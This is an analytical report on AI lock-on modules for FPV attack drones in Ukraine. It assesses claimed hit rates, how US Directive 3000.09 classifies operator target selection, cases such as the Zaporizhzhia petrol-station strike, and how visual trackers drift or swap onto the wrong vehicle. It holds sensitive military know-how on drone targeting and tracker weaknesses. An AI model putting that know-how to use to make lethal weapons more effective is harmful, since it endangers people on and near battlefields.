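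Pilots of Ukraine's 58th Brigade had been flying with TFL-1 since March of that year, but The Fourth Law did not publicly disclose its products until 15 July (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*). In September it announced mass production with Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes the combined drone as fire-and-forget, like the Javelin. It cost 18,500 hryvnias (about $448), half the average price in Sternenko's appeal, but the comparison is rough because his order included night-capable and fixed-wing models. Published prices for the module alone range from $50 to $100.

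NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, had delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, according to DroneXL (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation. Together these come to less than three percent of the nearly three million FPV drones Ukraine is thought to have built that year.

In 2026 the state began buying these drones through its ordinary channels. Once officials codify a drone, or enter it in the military's supply catalogue, it becomes easier to buy in quantity. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reported in April that officials had codified another model with TFL-1. Units can order the Kolibri 10 Advance through a state marketplace and pay for it with points earned for confirmed strikes. By July, Ukrainian factories were reportedly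 producing tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. The Bumblebee had also arrived in the tens of thousands, and a source told Janes that most Ukrainian strikes with the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from the same company, used AI guidance.

The total number of guided FPV drones is harder to establish. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) reports that drone contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth twice as much as a year earlier, with FPV drones the largest share, but it doesn't separate guided drones from hand-flown ones. In 2025, the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as last-mile targeting. The delivery numbers support the New York Times, which found at the end of that year that drones under full human control were still far more common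 and caused most battlefield wounds.

Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have a module like his within six to nine months. If Ukraine still builds about 250,000 FPV drones a month, as in 2025, "tens of thousands" would be between a tenth and a third of them. Other companies' modules would raise that share, and growth in drone production would lower it. His prediction was probably too optimistic, but he was right that use of these modules would grow.

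### How often these drones hit

The best-known performance claim comes from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS bases these figures on agreement among interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, and doesn't describe a count of flights behind them. They look like round estimates from experience, which have some value but aren't measurements. CSIS also says that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed, which fits only the top of the starting range, since going from 10 to 70 percent would be a sevenfold improvement.

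Azhnyuk's account of a brigade that went from 20 to 80 percent is narrower, and he called it preliminary. His company also claims that TFL-1 increases mission success two to four times while adding 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, repeats this claim and gives a hit rate of around 80 percent for the company's own drone. Four times 20 percent is 80 percent, so these may all be versions of one result. Azhnyuk was also among the people CSIS interviewed. The claims therefore can't be treated as independent confirmations of one another.

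| Claim | Who counted | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 10–20% to 70–80% | Nobody, as far as CSIS describes; interviewees agreed on it | Roughly, reaching the target, not a particular point on it |
| From 20% to 80% | One brigade, according to the maker's founder | Hitting the "end target", not defined further |
| Two to four times | The Fourth Law | "Mission success", not defined |
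| Over 70% for the Bumblebee | Its maker, in a sales pamphlet | A "direct hit", not defined |
| 819,737 strikes in 2025, all drones | Ukraine's defence ministry | A successful strike confirmed by drone video |

The last row is the official Ukrainian count, from Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*. It has the best evidence for each strike, because someone has to produce a video. But it combines reusable bomber drones with single-use FPV drones and doesn't include the number of drones launched, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

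Hit rates depend on what counts as a hit. In April 2025 a Bumblebee struck a Russian armoured vehicle, which kept moving until a second drone immobilised it. That could be counted as two hits out of two, or as one successful attack that took two drones. At Borysivka the drone reached the building, but it was unclear whether it had harmed anyone inside. Lipa was satisfied because the Russians would now have to move.

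If the brigade's figures are right and every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by that chance. That is five drones at 20 percent and 1.25 at 80 percent. A crew that sends five drones at 20 percent still has about a one in three chance of missing with all of them, while two drones at 80 percent will both miss only 4 percent of the time.

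The savings are large even on less generous assumptions. Suppose the $448 drone costs about a tenth more than it would without the module, in line with what Azhnyuk said when the module went on sale. Without the module, a hit costs around $2,000 in drones at a 20 percent hit rate. With it, a hit costs about $560 at 80 percent, or $1,120 at 40 percent. The module would pay for itself if it raised the rate from 20 to just 22 percent. Buying it makes sense even if the advertised hit rates are badly inflated, which may explain why Ukraine is buying so many without a careful trial.

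A hit rate of 80 percent would save fewer drones for highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to CSIS, and so need between 2 and 3.3 drones per hit rather than five. A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That seems to contradict the 80 percent figure, but a good pilot may well be more accurate than the software with a clear picture and less accurate when the picture disappears. Modules also take less than a day to learn, so part of their value is that less experienced soldiers can use them.

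Jakub Jajcay's records from his hand-flown FPV team allow a rough check. His team hit its intended target on 43 percent of sorties and lost about 37 percent to jamming and interference. If a module had turned all of those lost sorties into hits, the rate would have been about 80 percent. In practice it would save fewer, because some drones lose their link before the pilot has designated anything, although it might save some that were lost behind hills or to poor steering. A team like his could therefore reach 80 percent, but only under nearly ideal conditions.

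Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study with the 70 to 80 percent figure, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she said, and an AI system gives a company something attractive to sell. Most of the performance figures come from companies that sell modules or from people who work with them. Combat footage and repeat orders indicate that the modules work, but buyers should expect lower performance than the companies advertise.

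None of these figures measures how often the drone hit the object the pilot designated. If a tracker shifts from one truck to the truck behind it, the video still shows a drone hitting a truck, and the unit can record a successful strike. Finding such errors would require comparing the pilot's mark at lock with the point of impact for each flight. This is hardest when the link has failed, because the pilot's video stops before the drone arrives. A second drone can film the explosion, as one did at Borysivka, but it doesn't record where the pilot put the cursor. Lipa and Bober could be fairly sure they had hit the right place because they had chosen a building. They would have had much less evidence if they had chosen one truck in a moving column.

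## What exactly the operator has selected

A pilot who marks a truck usually means that particular vehicle. The software may have recorded something else, such as a spot on the road or the general look of a truck, and the difference doesn't show until the scene changes. Judging whether the drone hit the right truck therefore requires knowing what the software recorded as the target.

### Five things a mark can fix

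A designation can fix a patch of the image, one physical object, a place, a bounded group of objects, or a kind of object.

When the operator selects a patch of the image, the software stores the appearance of a small area around the cursor and searches each new image for the best match. It does not need training to recognise the target, so the operator can mark anything visible, including a doorway or a bunker. The "pixel lock" on NORDA's Underdog module suggests a tracker of this sort.

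A Javelin gunner who fits the track gates around a tank means to select that particular tank, wherever it drives. But camera images don't directly show that a tank is the same one as a second ago. Even a weapon built to follow one object has to infer this from the object's appearance and movement.

A place is a point on the map or on the ground. At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober chose the eastern side of a building. Because the building would not move, it made no practical difference whether the drone's software treated their choice as a place or as an object. The distinction can matter a great deal when the target is a vehicle, which can move after the operator selects it.

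A bounded group is a set of objects that the operator has picked out together, such as three trucks at a crossroads. The weapon's software determines which one to hit.

An operator who selects a kind of target gives the weapon only a description, such as "truck", "tank" or "radar transmitter". The Israeli Harpy works this way, and its operator may never have seen the transmitter it destroys or known it was there.

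Suppose three army trucks have halted on a road, and a pilot puts the cursor on the middle one and presses the button. While the drone is on its way, the marked truck drives off towards a barn. The truck behind it rolls forward into the gap, and a farmer's truck of similar build turns onto the road.

| What the mark fixed | What the drone may hit while working as designed |
| --- | --- |
| A patch of the image | Whatever now looks most like the marked patch, possibly the truck that rolled forward |
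| One object | Only the marked truck, on its way to the barn |
| A place | The truck that rolled forward, because it now stands on the spot |
| A bounded group | Any of the three army trucks |
| A kind of object | Any truck in view, including the farmer's |

Hitting the truck that rolled forward is a mistake if the mark designated one particular object, but a success if it designated the place, the group or the kind of object. The pilot made the same click in each case and may well have seen the same square close around the same truck.

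Products differ in whether the operator selects a place, a kind of target or a particular object. The pilot Mex set a rough point and left his software to settle on the nearby car, so his click selected something between a place and a kind of target, and the software then chose the object. The Bumblebee can apparently work from more than one sort of designation. Soldiers of the Khartia Brigade, cited in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), said that its AI can distinguish a specific target, lock onto it and finish the attack, with or without a pilot. A pilot can point at the target, but without one the drone presumably has to rely on a place or a description loaded beforehand.

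A designation can also change in flight. If a tracker loses the marked truck behind trees and resumes on the first truck to appear on the other side, the designation has changed from that particular truck to any truck, without anyone deciding to change it.

A designation can also combine a place with a type of target. A crew that fires a Harpoon at a ship's expected position has designated a ship near that point. If four ships were there and nothing distinguished them, a missile that homed in on one at random would hit the intended ship a quarter of the time.

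In the most extreme case, the operator selects only an area and sets no condition on what the weapon may attack there. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report on a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, which a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line, set to destroy whatever they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

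### Where US policy draws the line

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons partly by what the operator selects. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Directive binds only the US military, but its definitions have spread well beyond the Pentagon.

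The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that meets this definition is still autonomous if a person is watching and can override it. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used the phrase "a human operator". The current text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change probably means little.

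A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, but the operator must decide which individual targets or groups to attack. A drone with a lock-on module easily fits this definition if the pilot's mark picked out a particular object.

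The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous one depends on how people intend to use it. A drone can therefore meet both definitions if its software can select targets but its users intend it to attack only those a person has selected. Just Security gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example. They could plausibly count as autonomous by some measures, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. In such cases the classification depends on a setting and a procedure, and an army can change either without modifying the airframe.

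#### Groups, kinds and the acquisition basket

The most important boundary in the Directive is between a group of targets and a kind of target. A "specific target group" has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous when its operator selects "those six tanks" but not when the operator selects "T-72s", even if it destroys the same six tanks.

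The Directive has no separate category for places or patches of an image, but it addresses places in a passage on fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions. These munitions count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's acquisition basket (the area it can search) when the seeker switches on.

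This is a sensible way to treat a Harpoon, but it makes the operator's selection depend on a forecast. The crew has to know where the ship is heading, how old the report of its position is, and what other ships are in the area. A crew that fires on a fresh report into otherwise empty sea has effectively selected a ship, but a crew that fires the same missile on an hour-old report into a busy strait may not have. The passage also gives no minimum probability of success, so "maximize the probability" could describe a 99 percent chance or a 60 percent chance that was the best available.

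#### What falls outside the Directive, and what needs approval

The Directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, and it lists laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples. This excludes the TOW and the laser-guided Hellfire. The Directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons. Manually guided munitions are excluded because the Directive is concerned with machines selecting targets, whereas a TOW gunner keeps designating the target until impact. An FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand until impact would presumably be excluded for the same reason, but adding a lock-on module would bring it under the Directive.

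A weapon's classification determines who must approve it. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode are exempt, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks by shooting down missiles or other equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

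CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The policy instead subjects them to a demanding review. A developer therefore has a good reason to describe a product as attacking targets an operator has selected, and at some point an official has to document that the description is accurate.

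Software makes this harder to police than it was with missiles. A Javelin's role doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a lock-on module that follows only what the pilot marks could, after an update, also search for trucks by itself. In principle, the Directive covers such changes. A weapon that becomes autonomous through modification needs the senior review, and commanders may not modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. In practice, applying these rules depends on someone noticing that an update has changed what the weapon does when the operator clicks on a target.

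#### The rule to stop or ask

The exemption covers only the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons still need legal review and realistic testing. Under the Directive, weapons in both classes should also complete an attack within a time, an area and other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get more operator input before continuing.

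A Javelin meets this rule almost automatically, because it flies for only seconds and its seeker has a narrow field of view. The rule is harder to meet for a drone that has lost its link, which can't get more input and so must be able to give up the attack. The rule is also clearer about time and area than about the target's identity. If a tracker moves from the marked truck to the one behind it, the drone may still strike on time and on the right stretch of road. Within the rule, only the vaguer phrase about other constraints would cover this mistake. The Directive also covers it elsewhere, in its definition of an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to attack.

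Testing is meant to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way. That standard applies to the design and doesn't guarantee what a weapon will do on a given flight. The stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, explicitly not the lowest possible risk, while still carrying out missions.

The overarching requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The United States has defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level varies with the setting. That is reasonable, since the phrase has to cover both missile defence and a single drone. But it leaves the phrase too general to settle a disputed case, which has to be decided by the definitions of selection.

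### The 2026 order to update it

The 2023 wording of Directive 3000.09 may no longer be current. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

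The memorandum says little about what should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and leaves the definitions of selection and target groups unchanged. But one of its general requirements could matter, which is that AI adopted by the national security agencies must be controllable. The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading, a drone that finishes its attack after losing its link isn't controllable during those last seconds. The White House probably meant something looser, such as correcting the software after a bad result, since the strict reading would rule out the capability that is the main reason for buying lock-on drones.

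The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with an initial operating capability by October 2027.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would write some of the Directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill calls for human judgment but doesn't specify what that would involve. If the reporting requirement covers only weapons classified as autonomous, a semi-autonomous drone that hits the wrong truck might never appear in the reports.

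### A tank formation that scatters

Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, tests the idea of a specific target group with a hypothetical drone swarm. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches the swarm at it. The target matches the Directive's example almost word for word, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within its assigned area.

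The answer depends on what made the tanks a group. If the group is these six particular tanks, they remain the target wherever they go. If it is the formation, the group stopped existing when the tanks drove apart, and the authority to attack it arguably lapsed. If it is any tank inside the area's boundary, the operator has selected a kind of target rather than particular tanks, and the Directive rules that out for semi-autonomous weapons.

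Membership fits the word "discrete" best, but the swarm probably can't tell whether a tank it finds was part of the formation. In the 20 minutes before launch alone, a tank driving at 20 kilometres an hour could get almost seven kilometres away, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank under a tree has no evidence of where that tank was when reconnaissance spotted the formation. The tank might belong to another enemy unit, or to the brigade that launched the swarm.

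The rule about stopping or asking is a reasonable way to handle scattered tanks. A person can look at them and choose again if the link works, and the drones should give up the attack if it doesn't. Any enemy tank in the area may suit the commander just as well, and switching targets may be harmless in open country with no friendly forces nearby. But a commander who wants this wants a weapon that attacks a kind of object within an area, and such a weapon should go through the review for autonomous weapons.

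Tan adds that if the swarm goes on and attacks unlawfully, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The commander approved an attack on a formation, but the target was no longer a formation when the drones attacked it.

### Libya and Operation Spiderweb

Real cases are harder to classify than Tan's, mostly because outsiders don't know what the operators selected. Just Security recounts the dispute over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A 2021 United Nations report discussed the possibility that Libyan government forces had used it autonomously against convoys and retreating fighters. The drones reportedly attacked without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

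The lack of a data connection does not show that the Kargu-2 chose its own target. An FPV drone that loses its link after lock-on also attacks without one, even though a person chose its target. If somebody marked a particular vehicle before the connection ended, the Kargu-2 worked as a semi-autonomous weapon. If its operators sent it towards a road to find vehicles, they had chosen only a place and a type of target. This account does not establish which happened, so confident claims that Libya saw the first autonomous attack go beyond the evidence.

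Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course after losing the signal, and could use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

If an operator picked out a particular row of parked aircraft, that row is close to a textbook specific target group. Unlike Tan's tanks, parked aircraft are unlikely to scatter in the last minute, so its position still defines the group. The Directive also lets software rank targets that an operator has already selected. But "identify" could mean ranking the aircraft in a chosen row or searching the whole airfield for anything shaped like a bomber, and a short second-hand description can't show which of these the drones did. The difference might not have changed who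 got hurt on an airfield full of military aircraft, but it would matter a good deal at an airport that also handled passengers.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The main account is Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators say that the operators programmed the drone to fly to that station and, once close, to pick out its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise.

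It never got that far. As The Insider describes it, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

Different parts of the investigators' case support different conclusions. Meduza's *NYT* lists most of the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it doesn't show that software was choosing targets, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either.

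Investigators also found Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. But such a computer can do several jobs, and in this drone it was used partly for navigation. It stored images of the terrain so that the drone could stay on course by landmarks. Ukrainian intelligence has reported the same module in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider. The drone had hardware that could run target-recognition software, but that doesn't prove it ran any.

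The direct evidence on selection is the module's code, which Ukrainian officials say wasn't encrypted. They say they could read which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the central claim is true.

That claim rests on the word of one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones that hadn't exploded, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Accounts of the evidence also differ slightly. Kramer and Meduza report that the readable module came from the attack itself, while The Insider writes of modules in the wreckage of other drones. Because the drone hit a wall first, the point of impact isn't evidence of what it had picked out, or of whether it had picked out anything yet.

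The account is still probably right in outline. Ukraine had found drones with the same combination of a camera, a computer and no antenna before July, and says that Russia has been testing them on the city since May. Bondar calls the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. The strike is much weaker evidence that the software chose wrongly, because the immediate cause seems to have been that the drone failed to fly round a building. People had already put the three victims in danger by choosing to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, whatever the software did afterwards. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming at pumps and propane tanks there while testing these weapons.

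The strike is also harder to classify than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests. If the target was the station, a person selected it, and the software only chose which part to hit. If the target was a propane tank, nobody selected a particular one, and "propane tanks" is the kind of general class that the Directive excludes. But under the passage on acquisition baskets, if the tanks at that station were the only ones the drone could find when it began to look, its operators had in effect selected them, much as a Harpoon crew selects a lone ship. A Pentagon lawyer could then argue that the drone was semi-autonomous.

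What the operators selected depends largely on how far the software was free to search, which the investigators haven't made public. If it could search only the station, it would have narrowed the operators' choice, because a drone aimed only at coordinates hits whatever is there, while this one was also looking for a certain object. Some experts make a similar argument for putting AI in weapons generally, since a shell falls without any check on what is underneath it. If the drone could have flown on to a tank behind a restaurant three streets away, the software would have widened the choice to any propane tank in that part of the city.

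## How a tracker can end up on the wrong object

Even after the pilot has marked a truck and the software has recorded it correctly, the tracker has to find that truck again in every new image. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 600 images during a 20-second attack. If the tracker had a 99.9 percent chance of being right in each image, independently of the others, it would get through the attack without a mistake only 55 percent of the time. Real errors cluster when a tree or a second truck gets in the way, so a tracker may do far better than this over open ground and far worse near a wood. But even one mistake can spoil an attack, because the tracker starts each search where it last found its target.

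### How a visual tracker works

Most visual trackers store the appearance of whatever the operator marked. In each new image, they search near its last position, take the best match, and often update the stored appearance with that match.

A tracker that searches only near the target's last position saves computing power, which is scarce on a small drone, and ignores look-alikes elsewhere in the picture. But the target can jump out of the search area between two images if it moves quickly or the drone lurches. Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, add a third difficulty, occlusion, in which something comes between the camera and the target.

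The best match may still be a poor one, because some patch of the search area will always resemble the stored appearance more than the rest does, even if the truck has gone. Trackers therefore usually score each match, and designers can make them reject low scores. This catches many errors, but the wrong truck can also score highly. Borne and colleagues use such a filter and acknowledge that it doesn't stop confident false matches, a problem they describe as common to all trackers of this kind. This is one reason a lock indicator on the pilot's screen can't guarantee that the tracker is on the right target.

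Designers have changed what the tracker stores and how it compares images. Correlation filters, the usual method before deep learning, are fast but work poorly when the target is partly or fully hidden or changes shape. Siamese networks, which are neural networks trained to compare a stored picture with part of a new one, recognise the target more reliably. Transformers, a later kind of neural network, use more of the surrounding scene and are more accurate than Siamese networks. They also need more computing power, so a cheap drone module can't simply run the best tracker available.

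### The updating dilemma

A drone diving at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 22 metres a second. From 500 metres away, it halves its distance to a parked truck in 11 seconds, which doubles the truck's size in the picture. From 50 metres, the same doubling takes 1.1 seconds. The tracker can enlarge its first picture of the truck to compensate, but this doesn't add details the camera was too far away to capture. Many trackers therefore keep updating the stored appearance as the drone gets closer.

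Updating can also store the appearance of the wrong object. Suppose each new frame replaces 10 percent of the stored appearance, so that 0.9ⁿ of the original remains after *n* frames. If an obstruction covers the truck and the tracker keeps updating, 35 percent of the truck's appearance is left after 10 frames and 10 percent after 22, which is less than three quarters of a second at 30 frames per second. By then the stored appearance is mostly the obstruction's, and the tracker may stay on the obstruction when the truck comes out on the other side.

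A slower update keeps more of the truck's original appearance but makes the tracker worse at following real changes, so no fixed rate does both well. If each frame replaces only 1 percent of the stored picture, 80 percent of the truck's appearance remains after the same 22 frames. But when the truck doubles in size over 1.1 seconds, the slow tracker replaces less than 30 percent of its stored picture, while the fast one replaces about 97 percent.

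Designers usually respond by making the update conditional. Borne and colleagues let one of their trackers update only when its match score is high, and *SDG-Track* (2025) describes a tracker that waits to update until the target's outline has been stable for some time. Both methods rely on the tracker's own measurements to detect errors, so neither helps much when those measurements look good but the tracker is following the wrong object.

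SAM2, Meta's model for picking out objects in video, avoids some of this by always keeping the first image, in which a person marked the target. It also keeps the six most recent images, which cover a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second. Even a very short occlusion therefore fills that part of its memory with images that don't show the target. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, changed the memory so that it stops updating when the target is absent. They also reserved part of it for images that show the target next to a similar object, with the similar object marked as background.

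SAM2 proposes three outlines for the target in each image and keeps the one it scores highest. Videnović and colleagues made the second change because they found that, before SAM2 jumped to a look-alike, the look-alike had already appeared among the two outlines it rejected. Signs of a coming error were therefore available while the tracker was still on the right object. Adding the new memory to a faster tracker improved its results by up to 11 percent, and a version for small devices improved by 4 percent. These tests used general video, not footage of drone attacks, but similar objects pose the same problem in both.

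### Drift, track swap, coasting and re-acquisition

Drift is the gradual slide of a track from the designated object onto its background or something beside it. It comes from small errors that updates make permanent. If the tracker places its frame slightly too far left, the frame includes a strip of road, and the next update stores that strip as part of the truck. The following match can then settle a little further left. Each shift is too small to look like a mistake, but after a few seconds the frame may contain more road than truck.

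An object with repeating parts can cause a similar but smaller error. A tracker following one window of a building may move to the next window, which looks almost identical. Videnović and colleagues treat such patterns within a target mainly as a threat to accuracy. That is reasonable for a truck, because the drone would still hit the right vehicle, but less so for a building if the pilot chose the window because of who was behind it.

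In a track swap, the tracker switches from the designated object to one that looks similar. This happens when both are in the search area and the wrong one matches better, typically because they pass close together or one partly covers the other. A swap can take a single video frame. Afterwards the tracking box surrounds a complete vehicle, so the error can be harder to spot than drift. The US stop-or-ask rule helps little because the software detects no error.

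When the target disappears completely, many trackers coast, meaning that they estimate where it has gone from how it was moving, usually by assuming that it keeps the same speed and direction. Coasting is often the only way to keep following a target that passes behind a tree, but the estimate gets worse the longer the target is out of sight.

In re-acquisition, a tracker resumes a track after the object has been lost from view. This fails if the object reappears outside the search area or looks too different from its stored appearance. A larger search area makes the tracker more likely to find the object, but it also includes more look-alikes. The tracker can then resume on one of them, which is both a re-acquisition and a track swap.

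A tracker can switch to the wrong object even when every part of it works as designed. For example, a drone is tracking the rear of two identical delivery vans, which are driving 20 metres apart at 10 metres a second. Both vans slow to 5 metres a second as they go under a wide bridge, but the tracker still calculates the rear van's position from its old speed. After one second out of sight, the estimate is 10 metres past the point where the van disappeared. The rear van is actually at 5 metres and the front van is at 25, so the rear van is closer to the estimate. After two seconds, the vans are equally close to it. After three seconds, the estimate is 30 metres, while the rear van is at 15 and the front van is at 35. If the vans reappear then, the tracker switches to the front van because it is closer to the estimate.

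The camera's own movement makes the estimate harder, because even a parked truck moves across the picture when the drone turns. When Borne and colleagues switched off their system's correction for this, the tracker got through an average of 48 percent of a video before losing its target, down from 60 percent.

Re-acquisition worked in a demonstration in western Ukraine. An American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but the Kyiv Independent reports that it corrected itself and reached the car without help. Pictures from every side are a much better basis for recognition than one distant view in the pilot's goggles. The account doesn't mention any similar cars nearby, however, so the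 demonstration is better evidence that a drone can find a car again than that it can tell two apart.

### Following pixels or recognising a truck

A tracker that follows a pattern of pixels can lose a truck when it drives into shadow, because the shadow changes the pixels. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in his company's software is that it recognises a target through shadows and tree lines rather than locking onto a set of pixels.

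A neural network can recognise a truck in different light and from different angles because it learns from many pictures of trucks that vary in these ways. It comes to rely on features that stay the same, such as the general shape of a cab and cargo bed, which other trucks also have. A patch of mud or a torn tarpaulin might distinguish the marked truck, but a network trained to recognise trucks in general learns to ignore such details.

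Recognition by type can therefore make a swap more likely in a column of similar vehicles. If the marked truck goes behind a tree while another stays in view, a pixel tracker may find no match and report a loss, whereas a tracker that recognises trucks may switch to the visible one. Good trackers reduce this risk by also using position, movement and details specific to the individual vehicle. Type recognition probably improves tracking of a lone vehicle on a tree-lined road but has both benefits and drawbacks in traffic. No published test appears to compare the two approaches on the same group of similar vehicles.

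Camera quality limits how much an object's individual details can help a tracker. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge collection of drone video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but not yet a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Images too poor to show which side a soldier is on will often also be too poor to distinguish two trucks of the same model.

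Researchers have begun to test whether trackers can follow a specific individual. In *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026), a small quadcopter followed a person dressed in black and wasn't distracted by a person in red, even when only the person in red was in view. However, black and red clothes are much easier to tell apart than two green trucks. The quadcopter also sent its video to a powerful computer on the ground, which returned the steering commands, whereas a lock-on drone has to work without that link.

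### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare trackers on videos in which people have marked the target's true position. Borne and colleagues measure what share of each video a tracker gets through before its frame no longer overlaps the target at all. They tested two transformer-based trackers, OSTrack and MixFormerV2, on a standard collection of drone videos called UAV123 and on a copy with added moving shapes that covered the target.

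| Test | OSTrack | MixFormerV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original videos, every image processed without delay | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Original videos, 10 images a second with a delay | 56.2% | 52.2% |
| Added obstructions, 10 images a second with a delay | 50.9% | 44.5% |
| The same, with motion prediction and filtering of weak matches | 60.0% | 60.3% |

Slow processing did more damage than the added obstructions. Borne's team measured a speed of ten images a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, which is probably far more capable than any computer in a $50 to $100 drone module. A module can run a simpler tracker faster, but with some loss of accuracy. Results from a laboratory computer that processes every image immediately are therefore a poor guide to performance on a cheap drone.

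How long a tracker holds its target also depends on the type of difficulty. In the slow test with added obstructions, OSTrack on its own got through an average of 61 percent of a video before its first loss when there were look-alikes, 43 percent when something covered the target, and 16 percent when the picture changed quickly. MixFormerV2 did slightly worse in all three. Both trackers lasted longest in the videos with look-alikes, but look-alikes may be the most dangerous difficulty for a weapon, because they give the drone something else to hit.

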